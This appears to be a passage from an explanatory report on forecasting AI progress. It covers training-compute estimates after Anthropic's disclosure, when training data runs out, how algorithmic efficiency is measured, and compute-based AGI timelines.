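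The hardware estimate fell by only half, because a 16-bit operation takes about twice as much chip time as an 8-bit one. Nesov had judged the model's size partly from how much Anthropic could afford to spend on running it. At lower utilisation, a smaller model would cost as much to run as a larger one at higher utilisation. He chose the new assumptions to fit Anthropic's statement, so they aren't independent evidence for it, and other combinations of assumptions would fit too.

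The disclosure also does not rule out much larger runs. Kaplan's statement was about most released models, and Nesov thought Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models had probably used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's charts included three unreleased internal models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Outsiders may not have overestimated other companies' compute by as much as they did Anthropic's. McCandlish said Anthropic believed it trained models more efficiently than its competitors, though it could not see their data.

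### Effects on the trend lines

The older training compute estimates on the charts are mostly reliable. For example, OpenAI published GPT-3's parameter count and number of training tokens, so Anthropic's disclosures about Claude don't change the GPT-3 estimate. Recent estimates are less certain because they depend more on guesses.

If researchers had overestimated every model by the same factor, the whole line would move down but the growth rate would stay the same. If they overestimated only recent models, the true growth rate would be lower. Suppose compute appears to grow fivefold a year from 2020 to 2026, but the final estimate is four times too high. The corrected growth rate is

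5 / 4^(1/6) ≈ 4.0

or about fourfold a year. This is an illustration based on Nesov's correction for one family of models, and Epoch's estimates for other developers may be much closer. Even with an error this large, compute would still have grown about 4,000-fold over the six years, instead of about 16,000-fold.

The published margins of error don't account for a bias shared across the estimates. For the three-eras paper, Epoch AI tested the effect of errors by multiplying each estimate by a random number between one half and two. Random errors like these partly cancel out across many models, but errors don't cancel if researchers tend to overestimate. Epoch's later confidence intervals come from repeatedly resampling the models in its dataset, which doesn't correct a shared bias either.

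Researchers cannot replace their old estimates with Anthropic's figure, because "less than 10^26" is only an upper limit for most of the company's 2026 models and doesn't give each model's compute. The trend for the largest runs may not change, since Grok 4, not a Claude model, held the record in Epoch's estimate.

Laws that use compute thresholds are more directly affected. McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some highly capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June 2026. A 10^25 FLOP training run needs only about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, so regulators would have to watch many more developers. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN worried that international agreements to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters would also be harder to enforce.

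Outside estimates would improve if companies published more. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposed measuring how AI companies allocate their compute and gave a snapshot of its own figures. It also planned to let independent evaluators monitor these measurements from inside the company.

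## Forecasting when training data runs out, 2022 to 2026

Forecasters expected training data to run short before the other inputs they measure. In 2022, Epoch AI's researchers expected developers to use up the best text within about two years, so their forecast was an early chance to test whether measuring an input leads to reliable predictions.

### Finding where two curves cross

Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, compared the amount of text in existence with the amount in the largest training sets:

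1. They estimated the stock of text. For text of any quality, they combined five rough methods, such as multiplying the number of internet users by how much each one writes. For high-quality text, they added up books, scientific papers and public code, then assumed that these made up 30–50% of the total, as in existing training sets.
2. They projected the growth of training sets in two ways. One extrapolated the past trend, a doubling about every 16 months. The other started from projected compute, because under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law the best dataset size grows with the square root of compute.
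3. They found the year in which the largest training set would be as big as the stock.

The 2022 paper "Will We Run Out of Data?" counted text as high-quality if it had passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review or upvotes from readers. It estimated that there were about 9 trillion words of such text, growing 4–5% a year, while the largest training sets already contained 2 trillion. The paper projected the growth of training sets in two ways, from past trends and from the compute expected to be available. Under both projections, developers would use all the high-quality text by about 2024. For low-quality text, the median dates were 2032 and 2040, respectively.

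In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) moved the date to 2028. They now estimated an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their 80% interval for when developers would be using all of it was 2026 to 2032.

Two findings by other researchers account for most of the increase:

- **Filtering.** Carefully filtered web text can train models better than collections of books and papers. The web is much larger, so this raised the estimate about fivefold.
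- **Repetition.** Developers can train a model on the same text several times with little loss of benefit. This raised the effective stock by another factor of two to five.

Multiplying the 2022 figure of roughly 10 trillion tokens by both factors gives 100 trillion to 250 trillion.

The first forecast was right about demand. By 2024, roughly on schedule, the largest known training sets had about 15 trillion tokens, more than the 2022 estimate of about 11 trillion for the entire stock of high-quality text. Developers could exceed that stock because ordinary web pages could replace much of the curated text.

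### A crossing date in round numbers

If the stock stays fixed, then

years until crossing = ln(S / D) / ln g

where S is the stock, D is the largest training set today and g is the factor by which training sets grow each year. Suppose S is 300 trillion tokens, D is 15 trillion in 2024 and g is 2.5. The stock is 20 times the training set, and ln 20 / ln 2.5 is about 3.3 years, so the curves cross in 2027.

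Doubling the stock to 600 trillion tokens delays the date when training data runs out by only nine months. A tenfold increase, from the bottom of the confidence interval to the top, delays it by two and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that including private messages and closed social media platforms could raise the raw stock to 3 quadrillion tokens, but would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half. Training on this data would also seriously violate users' privacy.

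The growth rate matters more. If compute grows fourfold a year and developers follow the scaling law, training sets only double each year, and the crossing moves to late 2028.

To make models cheaper to run, though, developers often train them on more text than is optimal under the scaling law. Meta's Llama 3-70B was trained on about ten times as many tokens per parameter as Chinchilla. At a fixed compute budget, raising this ratio by a factor of k requires √k times as many tokens. A hundredfold increase therefore requires ten times as much text, which means text runs out more than three years earlier if training sets double annually. Villalobos and colleagues found that developers would run out in 2025 if they overtrained models a hundredfold, and in 2027 if they did so fivefold.

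Progress would not stop immediately if training data ran out. Developers could keep training larger models on the same amount of data, which might give gains equivalent to a further hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off.

### Four limits on training runs by 2030

In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* compared data with three other possible constraints and estimated the largest training run each would allow by the end of the decade.

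| Constraint | Estimated supply by 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays inside the run | Up to nine months of training | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

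The last constraint exists because a model's layers run in sequence, and chips need time to pass results to one another. Developers can process more text in parallel, but beyond a certain point the model learns little more from each step. A large enough model would therefore take too long to train however many chips the developer had.

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, enough to continue fourfold annual growth until then. It expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. Its power estimate started from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained using 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. The researchers expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, shorter number formats to double the efficiency again, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would reduce the power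 needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need roughly 200 times as much power as Llama's, or about 6 gigawatts.

Data was the most uncertain constraint. The estimate included images and video, which might contribute about as many tokens as text, although nobody knew how much they would improve a model's reasoning. At the low end of the range, data would allow a smaller training run than chips would, so the order in which the limits would be reached was only a best guess.

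The analysis covered what was technically possible and assumed that someone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* later described another difficulty, the years it can take to build the largest data centres.

In 2025, Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which again found that growth could continue through the decade. One of its headings reads "Data won't run out by 2030, although human-generated text might". Training sets for language models had been growing 2.7-fold a year, but Epoch expected more of the growth to come from images, video and AI-generated text. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were already generating about 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year, more than twice the largest known training set at the time.

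### Whether scarcity has slowed companies

The 2024 forecast's range of dates began in 2026, and there is little sign so far that a lack of text has held back the leading companies. Kaplan's charts show pretraining loss still falling at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Better algorithms can also lower loss, so the charts don't show that either company found more text.

Anthropic's models may need less text than forecasters expected. Villalobos and colleagues projected a training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 2028, which implies about 3 × 10^27 in 2026 if compute grows fourfold a year. According to backslashN, most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning. At Chinchilla's ratio, 10^26 FLOP is enough to train on about 18 trillion tokens. With ten times as many tokens per parameter, it is enough for about 58 trillion, still far below 300 trillion.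 Larger runs at Anthropic or elsewhere may have used much more.

Spending is another indication of whether data has become the bottleneck. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues noted that companies spent far more on compute than on data, and expected this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. In the 2026 essay *A Stargate for Data*, willdepue estimated that AI companies were paying outside suppliers about $7 billion a year for data. Anthropic alone was spending more than that on compute every quarter.

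But data spending is rising quickly. In *大模型竞争进入下半场*, an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, 姚 (2026) reported that Snorkel AI, which sells finished training datasets, had tripled its valuation to more than $3.5 billion within a year. willdepue expected total data spending to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030.

A panel convened by Stanford University concluded in November 2026 that new, high-quality data for scaling was already running short (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). It expected the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. This is compatible with Epoch's view that text may run out without stopping progress.

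Epoch AI's recent work has focused on the supply of computing. Its *AI scaling* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for tokens from AI models was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them.

A forecast based on a single worldwide total will also miss local shortages. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and the Chinese government plans to build national datasets by 2028. willdepue argued that shortages also vary by profession. He thought models would be as good at accounting or legal advice as at programming if developers had equally good data for all three, but much accounting and legal knowledge is in private files or has never been written down.

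### Repeating and rewriting text

*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites experiments in which training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. After that, the benefit of repetition shrinks quickly. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) adds that enough repetition makes a model worse at predicting text it hasn't seen.

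Developers can also have a language model rewrite existing documents, for example by turning a web page into a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, describe such rewrites as a standard ingredient of pretraining data. They extended Hoffmann's formula to predict how well the method works:

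L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the number of natural tokens available. E, previously a constant, now depends on R, because rewritten text differs from the text researchers test the model on. F is a penalty for repeating natural text.

They fitted the formula to small models and used it to choose the best mixture for a run of 10^22 FLOP. The predicted best share of rewrites was 32%, up from less than 10% for the smallest runs. They then tested four mixtures at that size, and the 32% mixture had the lowest loss on general text, within 1.1% of the predicted loss.

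On 10 of 16 sources, the 10^22 FLOP model predicted text better than the model that rewrote its training text, despite using a tenth of the training compute, though it was slightly worse on average. This bears on the worry that a model trained on synthetic data might never surpass the model that wrote it. Rewrites helped most with mathematics and code, but the rewriter had trained on better data in those subjects, so some of this gain came from extra human text.

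A second experiment avoided that problem. Roberts and colleagues trained the rewriter and the new model, which were the same size, on the same 5 billion tokens of natural text. Adding rewrites still beat the best result from natural text alone at every size they tried, up to 3 billion parameters. Rewriting a fixed body of text can therefore improve a model more than training on it repeatedly.

These runs were at least 10,000 times smaller than a 10^26 FLOP run, so the method may work less well for the largest models. Epoch AI had also warned in 2024 about model collapse, in which models trained too heavily on AI-written text get worse or stop improving.

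### Generating data through reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs far less human text. A model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model checks the answers, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. lvwerra's *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier* gives the example of fixing a reported software bug, where developers can run the project's existing tests to check the fix.

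For DeepSeek's R1 model, Epoch estimated that tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems led to trillions of generated tokens, or around 100,000 for each human-written one. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on Epoch's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, at about the time companies turned to this kind of training.

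There are two main doubts about how much further reinforcement learning can improve models. willdepue thought developers were running short of problems hard enough to teach their models anything. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that natural text will run out around 2029, and suggests that progress may still depend on it because reinforcement learning may mostly bring out abilities a model already gained in pretraining. Even if these doubts are right, the faster growth since 2024 shows that the method has been very useful so far.

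### What a measured limit can predict

If developers have no substitute for an input, growth must slow when the input runs out. Otherwise, the exhaustion date is roughly when developers will need to change methods, and how much they slow down depends on the cost of the substitute.

For rewriting, Roberts and colleagues' cost formula gives a rough answer:

total compute = 6ND + 4N_r RD

where N_r is the number of parameters in the rewriter. If the rewriter is as large as the new model and 32% of the tokens are rewrites, compute rises by 21%. If all of them are rewrites, it rises by 67%. Epoch's more speculative estimate in 2024 was that synthetic data would double the compute needed. When compute is growing fourfold a year, a doubling costs developers only six months.

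That calculation assumes that synthetic text works as well as natural text in the largest runs, which nobody has shown publicly. If developers use compute to replace data, the supply of chips and power also becomes more important. A forecaster in 2022 would have been right to predict that a shortage of high-quality text would lead to heavier filtering, more repetition and a search for other data, but a prediction that it would end scaling would have proved wrong within two years.

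Better training methods could also reduce how much text a model needs. Villalobos and colleagues cited an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, but they did not know how much of that improvement came from using data more efficiently.

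## Estimating algorithmic efficiency, 2022 to 2026

Algorithmic efficiency is the hardest input to measure. Researchers can roughly count chips, dollars and tokens, but they have no unit for ideas about how to train a model. So they estimate how much AI would have improved from extra compute and data alone, then credit the rest to better algorithms. Mistakes in the compute figures or in the measure of performance therefore end up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

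In 2020, Hernandez and Brown estimated algorithmic progress by retraining newer image classifiers to match AlexNet's accuracy and comparing the compute required. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found that choosing a different target accuracy could change this kind of estimate about tenfold. Early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so better algorithms seem to have saved little, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard one, so nearly all the progress seems to come from algorithms.

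### Fitting a scaling law with a term for time

Erdil and Besiroglu avoided choosing a target. They drew on a dataset of 124 image classifiers, with each one's published accuracy on ImageNet, training compute, number of training images and year, and fitted a single formula to all of them. In this formula, accuracy depends on an effective compute budget and an effective data budget. The compute budget is

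C = α₁ + α_year × (year − 2012) + α_compute × ln(compute)

where α₁ is a constant, α_year is what a year of better methods adds, and α_compute is what extra compute adds. Waiting a year raises C by α_year. A developer could get the same increase straight away by raising ln(compute) by α_year / α_compute. The time it takes for the required compute to halve is therefore

halving time in months = 12 × ln 2 × α_compute / α_year

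The fitted values were 0.154 for α_compute and 0.159 for α_year, which implies that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu's main estimate was nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25. The equivalent yearly term for data was small and not statistically significant, so better methods had mainly reduced the compute needed rather than the number of images.

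Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did the same for text. They started from Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, but replaced the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D with effective quantities that grow over time:

L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(n(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(d(Y − Y₀))

Y is the year a model came out, Y₀ is a base year, and n and d are the rates at which researchers learn to make better use of parameters and data. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the two rates add up. If T_N and T_D are the times in which effective parameters and effective data double, the doubling time for effective compute is

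T = 1 / (1/T_N + 1/T_D)

For example, if effective parameters doubled every 24 months and effective data every 12, effective compute would double every eight months with no change in the hardware.

Ho and colleagues collected results for more than 400 language models from 2012 to 2023, mostly from published papers, and tested 25 models themselves. About 231 of the models had all the information needed for the analysis. They measured performance by how well each model predicted three standard collections of text, two from Wikipedia and one called the Penn Treebank. They compared about 90 versions of the formula by checking how well each one predicted the performance of models left out of the fit.

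The paper's preferred model estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which is a 2.7-fold reduction a year (1.8 to 6.3). This is much faster than the halving every two to three years that Cotra had assumed. Pooling the ten best models gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months.

Extrapolating from these rates, Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms had the same effect between 2014 and 2023 as increasing compute about 22,000-fold, while actual training compute grew about a millionfold. They also tried to divide the improvement in performance between compute and algorithms. Because the split depends on whether the new algorithms or the extra compute are added first, they averaged over every possible order. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement to compute and 5–40%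 to algorithms.

They warned that they had not seen a gain of 22,000-fold, or even 10,000-fold, anywhere in their data. Developers had increased compute and adopted better methods at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate. The formula also could not distinguish better use of data from better data.

The researcher Parker Whitfill also pointed out that the formula assumes all developers have equally good algorithms at any given time. If those with the most compute also have the best algorithms, the fit will attribute some of the gains from algorithms to compute. Anson Ho, a joint first author of the 2024 paper, called this criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He wrote that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than his paper's estimate.

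### Later estimates and what they hold fixed

Loss on old collections of text says little about improvements in post-training, so later researchers turned to benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, then fitted

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k shows how much capability rises with compute, and b shows how good a model's algorithms and data are. To estimate k, they needed models that differed only in compute. They had three suitable groups, Meta's LLaMA, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability score fell by a factor of

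e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

each year. Dividing by k makes the answer very sensitive to it. The Llama 2 models alone give a fourfold yearly gain, while the Llama 3.1 models give a 20-fold one, and Ho and colleagues did not know why Llama 3.1 was so different. Their full range was from no improvement to 50-fold. They also estimated progress among the models with the best algorithms at each point, whether or not these were the most capable, and got about ninefold.

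A simpler method is to pick a benchmark score and draw a line through the models that successively reached it with less compute. For models released between 2023 and 2025, this method gives an estimated 16- to 60-fold annual fall in the compute needed to match an existing score. The lower figure is the median across scores and the higher is a weighted average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with roughly a tenth of the training compute.

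Catching up is easier than leading, partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model on the output of a larger one. The catch-up rate includes only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took 3% as much compute to train. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their sixfold estimate for this reason. Catch-up rates show how soon a developer with less funding could match today's best models, but not how quickly the best models will improve.

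They are also very noisy, because each line may pass through only a few models. Some lines imply that the compute requirement falls 30,000-fold a year. If the first model to reach a score used an unusually large amount of compute, the later decline can look much steeper than it was.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured the efficiency of running AI models rather than training them. They combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. For a given score, the price of running the best-value models fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they used only open-weight models, which sell for close to cost because any company can run them, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. The remaining efficiency gain was about threefold a year.

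Prices fell faster for models with higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest-scoring group. These figures include closed models and the effect of cheaper hardware. An average across score levels therefore depends on which levels the researchers include.

| Estimate | What stays fixed | What falls | Fall per year |
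|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Accuracy on ImageNet | Training compute | 2.5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on standard texts | Pretraining compute | 2.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | Benchmark score | Cost of running open-weight models, adjusted for hardware | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Combined score on many benchmarks | Training compute, leaving out distilled models | 6-fold |
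| Catch-up lines, 2023 to 2025 | Combined benchmark score | Training compute of the cheapest model to reach it | 16- to 60-fold |

The three lowest figures measure different things, so *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) warns against treating their agreement as evidence. It proposes that running costs fell mainly because of distillation, which has little to do with the training methods in Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate.

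The same essay questions a guess by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year by 2025. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak speed, but utilisation drops to 40% when it buys more, because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get utilisation back to 60%, they could reasonably call that a 1.5-fold improvement in efficiency. But a forecaster who multiplied it by the growth in the number of chips would count the same gain twice, because the chips are running at the same 60% as before.

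### Gains that depend on the size of the training run

All the yearly figures for training assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones, but some methods help much more in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture of experts might make training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 FLOP, but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

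Suppose developers adopt this technique when their largest runs use 10^20 FLOP, and then change only the amount of compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, they reach 10^25 FLOP after about eight years. Over that time, the technique's advantage over the old method rises from 1.1-fold to fourfold, or by about 17% a year. A researcher who compared the new models with the old method would report steady algorithmic progress, even though nobody had invented anything since the first year. A university that could still afford only 10^20 FLOP would have just the initial 10% gain.

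Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for this effect in real models. They trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, a type of network common in language modelling before the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Most other improvements were small and did not depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main changes made to the Transformer since 2017 and found that loss still fell with compute at almost the same rate. Most of the individual changes they tested saved less than half the compute. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains, including the gain from switching from LSTMs, predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but using all the changes together gave a 7.9-fold gain.

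The mathematics follows from scaling laws. Suppose that the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^(−p) with the old method and C^(−q) with the new one, where C is training compute. To match a new model trained with compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p), so

efficiency gain = constant × C^(q/p − 1)

The gain is the same at every scale if p and q are equal, but it grows with compute if q is larger.

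Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the compute that notable models were using by 2023, about 10^22 FLOP. They estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year:

- Replacing LSTMs with Transformers contributed 352-fold.
- Following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on model size and data, instead of Kaplan and colleagues', contributed 3.7-fold.
- The remaining improvements contributed about 2.6-fold.

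The first two depend on scale and make up 88% of the total, measured logarithmically. By contrast, Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that the Transformer was equivalent to only about 7.2 times more compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. Their method would have attributed much of the Transformer's growing advantage to the passage of time.

The growth rate also depends on which older method researchers use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with increasing compute. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold.

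The exact numbers are uncertain. All the LSTM runs were so small that the estimate for 2023 requires extending the curve by about five orders of magnitude, an extrapolation Anson Ho called heroic in his essay for Epoch AI. A small error in either exponent would greatly change the result. Few researchers have studied how to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The experiments also did not test better data or post-training.

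The finding that Transformers gain more from scale is more secure, since other researchers had seen it in speech models. Forecasters therefore can't treat compute and algorithms as independent, because some of the measured progress in algorithms would stop if developers stopped increasing compute. Still, some scale-dependent gains are real algorithmic progress. Switching from LSTMs to Transformers already reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels, without requiring larger training runs.

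Davidson suggested how AI companies could separate the effect of better algorithms from that of extra compute. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, using better algorithms. It calculates from its older scaling curve that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, a gain of about 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of extra compute, the company should also train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain at constant compute is 2.5-fold.

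Davidson thought companies probably compare their algorithms with recent ones, in which case scale dependence would inflate their figures only slightly. It could inflate estimates that go back to the LSTMs of 2012 more, because compute has grown so much since then. Davidson's numbers are invented too, and outsiders can't check his guess unless companies publish their scaling curves.

### Better data or better models

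Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Anson Ho began to suspect that something was missing when he compared GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If efficiency had improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He thought better data and the way efficiency gains depend on scale both helped explain this mismatch, but he wasn't sure they explained all of it.

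The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han tested the effect of data directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They chose an openly published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes, which ranged from GPT-2's to OLMo 2's, covered such things as the model's design, its learning rate and the method of adjusting its parameters. The earliest dataset, OpenWebText, had about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. Later datasets drew on the whole web and used much better filters, including models trained to predict which pages would be most useful.

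They then trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Loss would have been a poor measure because the training data differed, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. This made the results noisier, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

Between 2019 and 2025, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two kinds of improvement were mostly independent, since adding their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. New recipes therefore rarely needed new data to be useful. Multiplying the gains gives about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, with data alone accounting for 1.5-fold a year and recipes for 1.2-fold.

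Patel and Han stressed that their runs were small. At 10^19 FLOP, they used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10^26 FLOP run. Small models can absorb relatively little, so it matters more that every page is useful. Large models can learn from a wider mixture, and developers who filter too strictly may have to repeat the same text many times, which can do more harm than including some poor pages. The 12-fold gain might therefore be much smaller in the largest runs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a larger study, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP, in which most older web datasets differed in efficiency by no more than about threefold, though some newer datasets did better.

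The experiment also underestimates the gains from better recipes. Many changes since 2019 made it possible to train large models by preventing runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. These changes save little compute in a small run that would have worked without them. The comparison also starts with GPT-2, which is already a Transformer, so it leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found.

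A rougher comparison also suggests that data played a large role. Nanochat, a small model described in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. The essay tentatively divides this 600-fold reduction into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 2.5-fold from using the hardware better, 5-fold from better learning algorithms and 8-fold from better data. The total comes from actual costs, but the breakdown is largely guesswork.

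If data has been the main source of progress, further gains may depend on synthetic data, which Patel and Han did not test.

### Using a single yearly figure

Forecasting models usually need one number for algorithmic progress, so their builders have to combine these estimates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, needed one to study whether AI that does AI research could keep speeding up its own progress without more chips. He gave half the weight to the decline in running costs on GPQA Diamond and a sixth each to three estimates based on training:

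| Source of the estimate | Yearly gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Running costs | 3.2-fold | 1/2 |
| Language models, 2024 | 2.7-fold | 1/6 |
| Image classifiers, 2022 | 2.5-fold | 1/6 |
| Only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 1/6 |

The result was about 2.5-fold a year. Running costs were the most relevant measure for Tadepalli because his model concerns how many AI researchers a fixed number of chips can run. A forecast of the next large model's capabilities would need a different average. The lowest of the four figures also leaves out the whole benefit of switching to Transformers, including the part developers could have had at constant compute.

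Tadepalli found that uncertainty about efficiency affected his conclusion more than all his other inputs combined. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency growth produced a self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

Anson Ho's best guess was that training efficiency, including post-training, improved about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and 50-fold. A thousandfold gain would take ten years at the low end of that range and less than two at the high end.

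Newer models match older ones with far less compute, which is strong evidence that efficiency has improved quickly. For example, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored much higher than GPT-3 on MMLU after about the same amount of training compute, which suggests a gain of two- to fivefold a year. But no single yearly figure describes algorithmic progress in general. A figure is meaningful only for a stated task, amount of compute and older method, and only if it is clear whether better data and distillation count. Forecasters who multiply such a figure by expected compute growth should use a wide range, and a lower one if they expect compute to grow more slowly than it did when researchers made the measurement.

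## From inputs back to dates, 2023 to 2026

Almost as soon as Epoch's measurements were available, forecasters began using them to predict when AGI would arrive. They still had to estimate how much progress AGI would require, which nobody had found a way to measure.

### Three models built on compute

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy kept Cotra's estimates of how much compute AGI would need, but changed the estimate of how quickly developers would reach that amount. He defined AGI as AI that could readily perform nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. In his model, AI that can do part of the work of improving chips and algorithms speeds up progress in both. It also enlarges the economy, which pays for bigger training runs.

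Davidson was mainly interested in the period between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could automate all of them. He estimated its length as follows:

1. He guessed that the more capable AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute, or four orders of magnitude. He thought anything from one to eight was plausible.
2. In a simple calculation, human investment alone increased effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so the period lasted eight years. A more detailed version with extra bottlenecks gave 12 years.
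3. He added the work that AI would do on chips and algorithms, which shortened the period to five years.
4. He ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The median was about three years.

The model's median date for AGI was 2043, ten years earlier than in Cotra's framework. Besides the help from AI, Davidson allowed for more spending on the largest training run and for developers using huge amounts of computing to run AI systems after training them.

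Davidson still had to guess the size of the gap between partial and full automation, with only weak evidence from biology and machine learning. He also had to guess the compute needed for AGI, and his median was 10^36 FLOP using 2020 algorithms.

Epoch AI tried to estimate the requirement without using the brain. Its Direct Approach (2023), by Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, started from scaling laws. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, E is the loss of an ideal predictor and L is the model's loss. The smaller the difference, the more text an ideal judge needs to tell the model's writing from a person's. On average, the judge needs about

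tokens = ln(k) / (L − E)

where k is the odds the judge wants before deciding. If L − E is 0.01 and the judge wants odds of 100 to 1, about 460 tokens are enough. If more training cuts the difference to 0.001, the judge needs about 4,600. A model whose research papers were indistinguishable from those of human scientists could presumably do much of a scientist's work, and the scaling law gives the compute needed to train it.

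This method replaces the comparison with the brain, but a forecaster still has to guess how long the indistinguishable text must be and how much worse real judges are than an ideal one. It also assumes that a model that can imitate the written results of a job could do the job.

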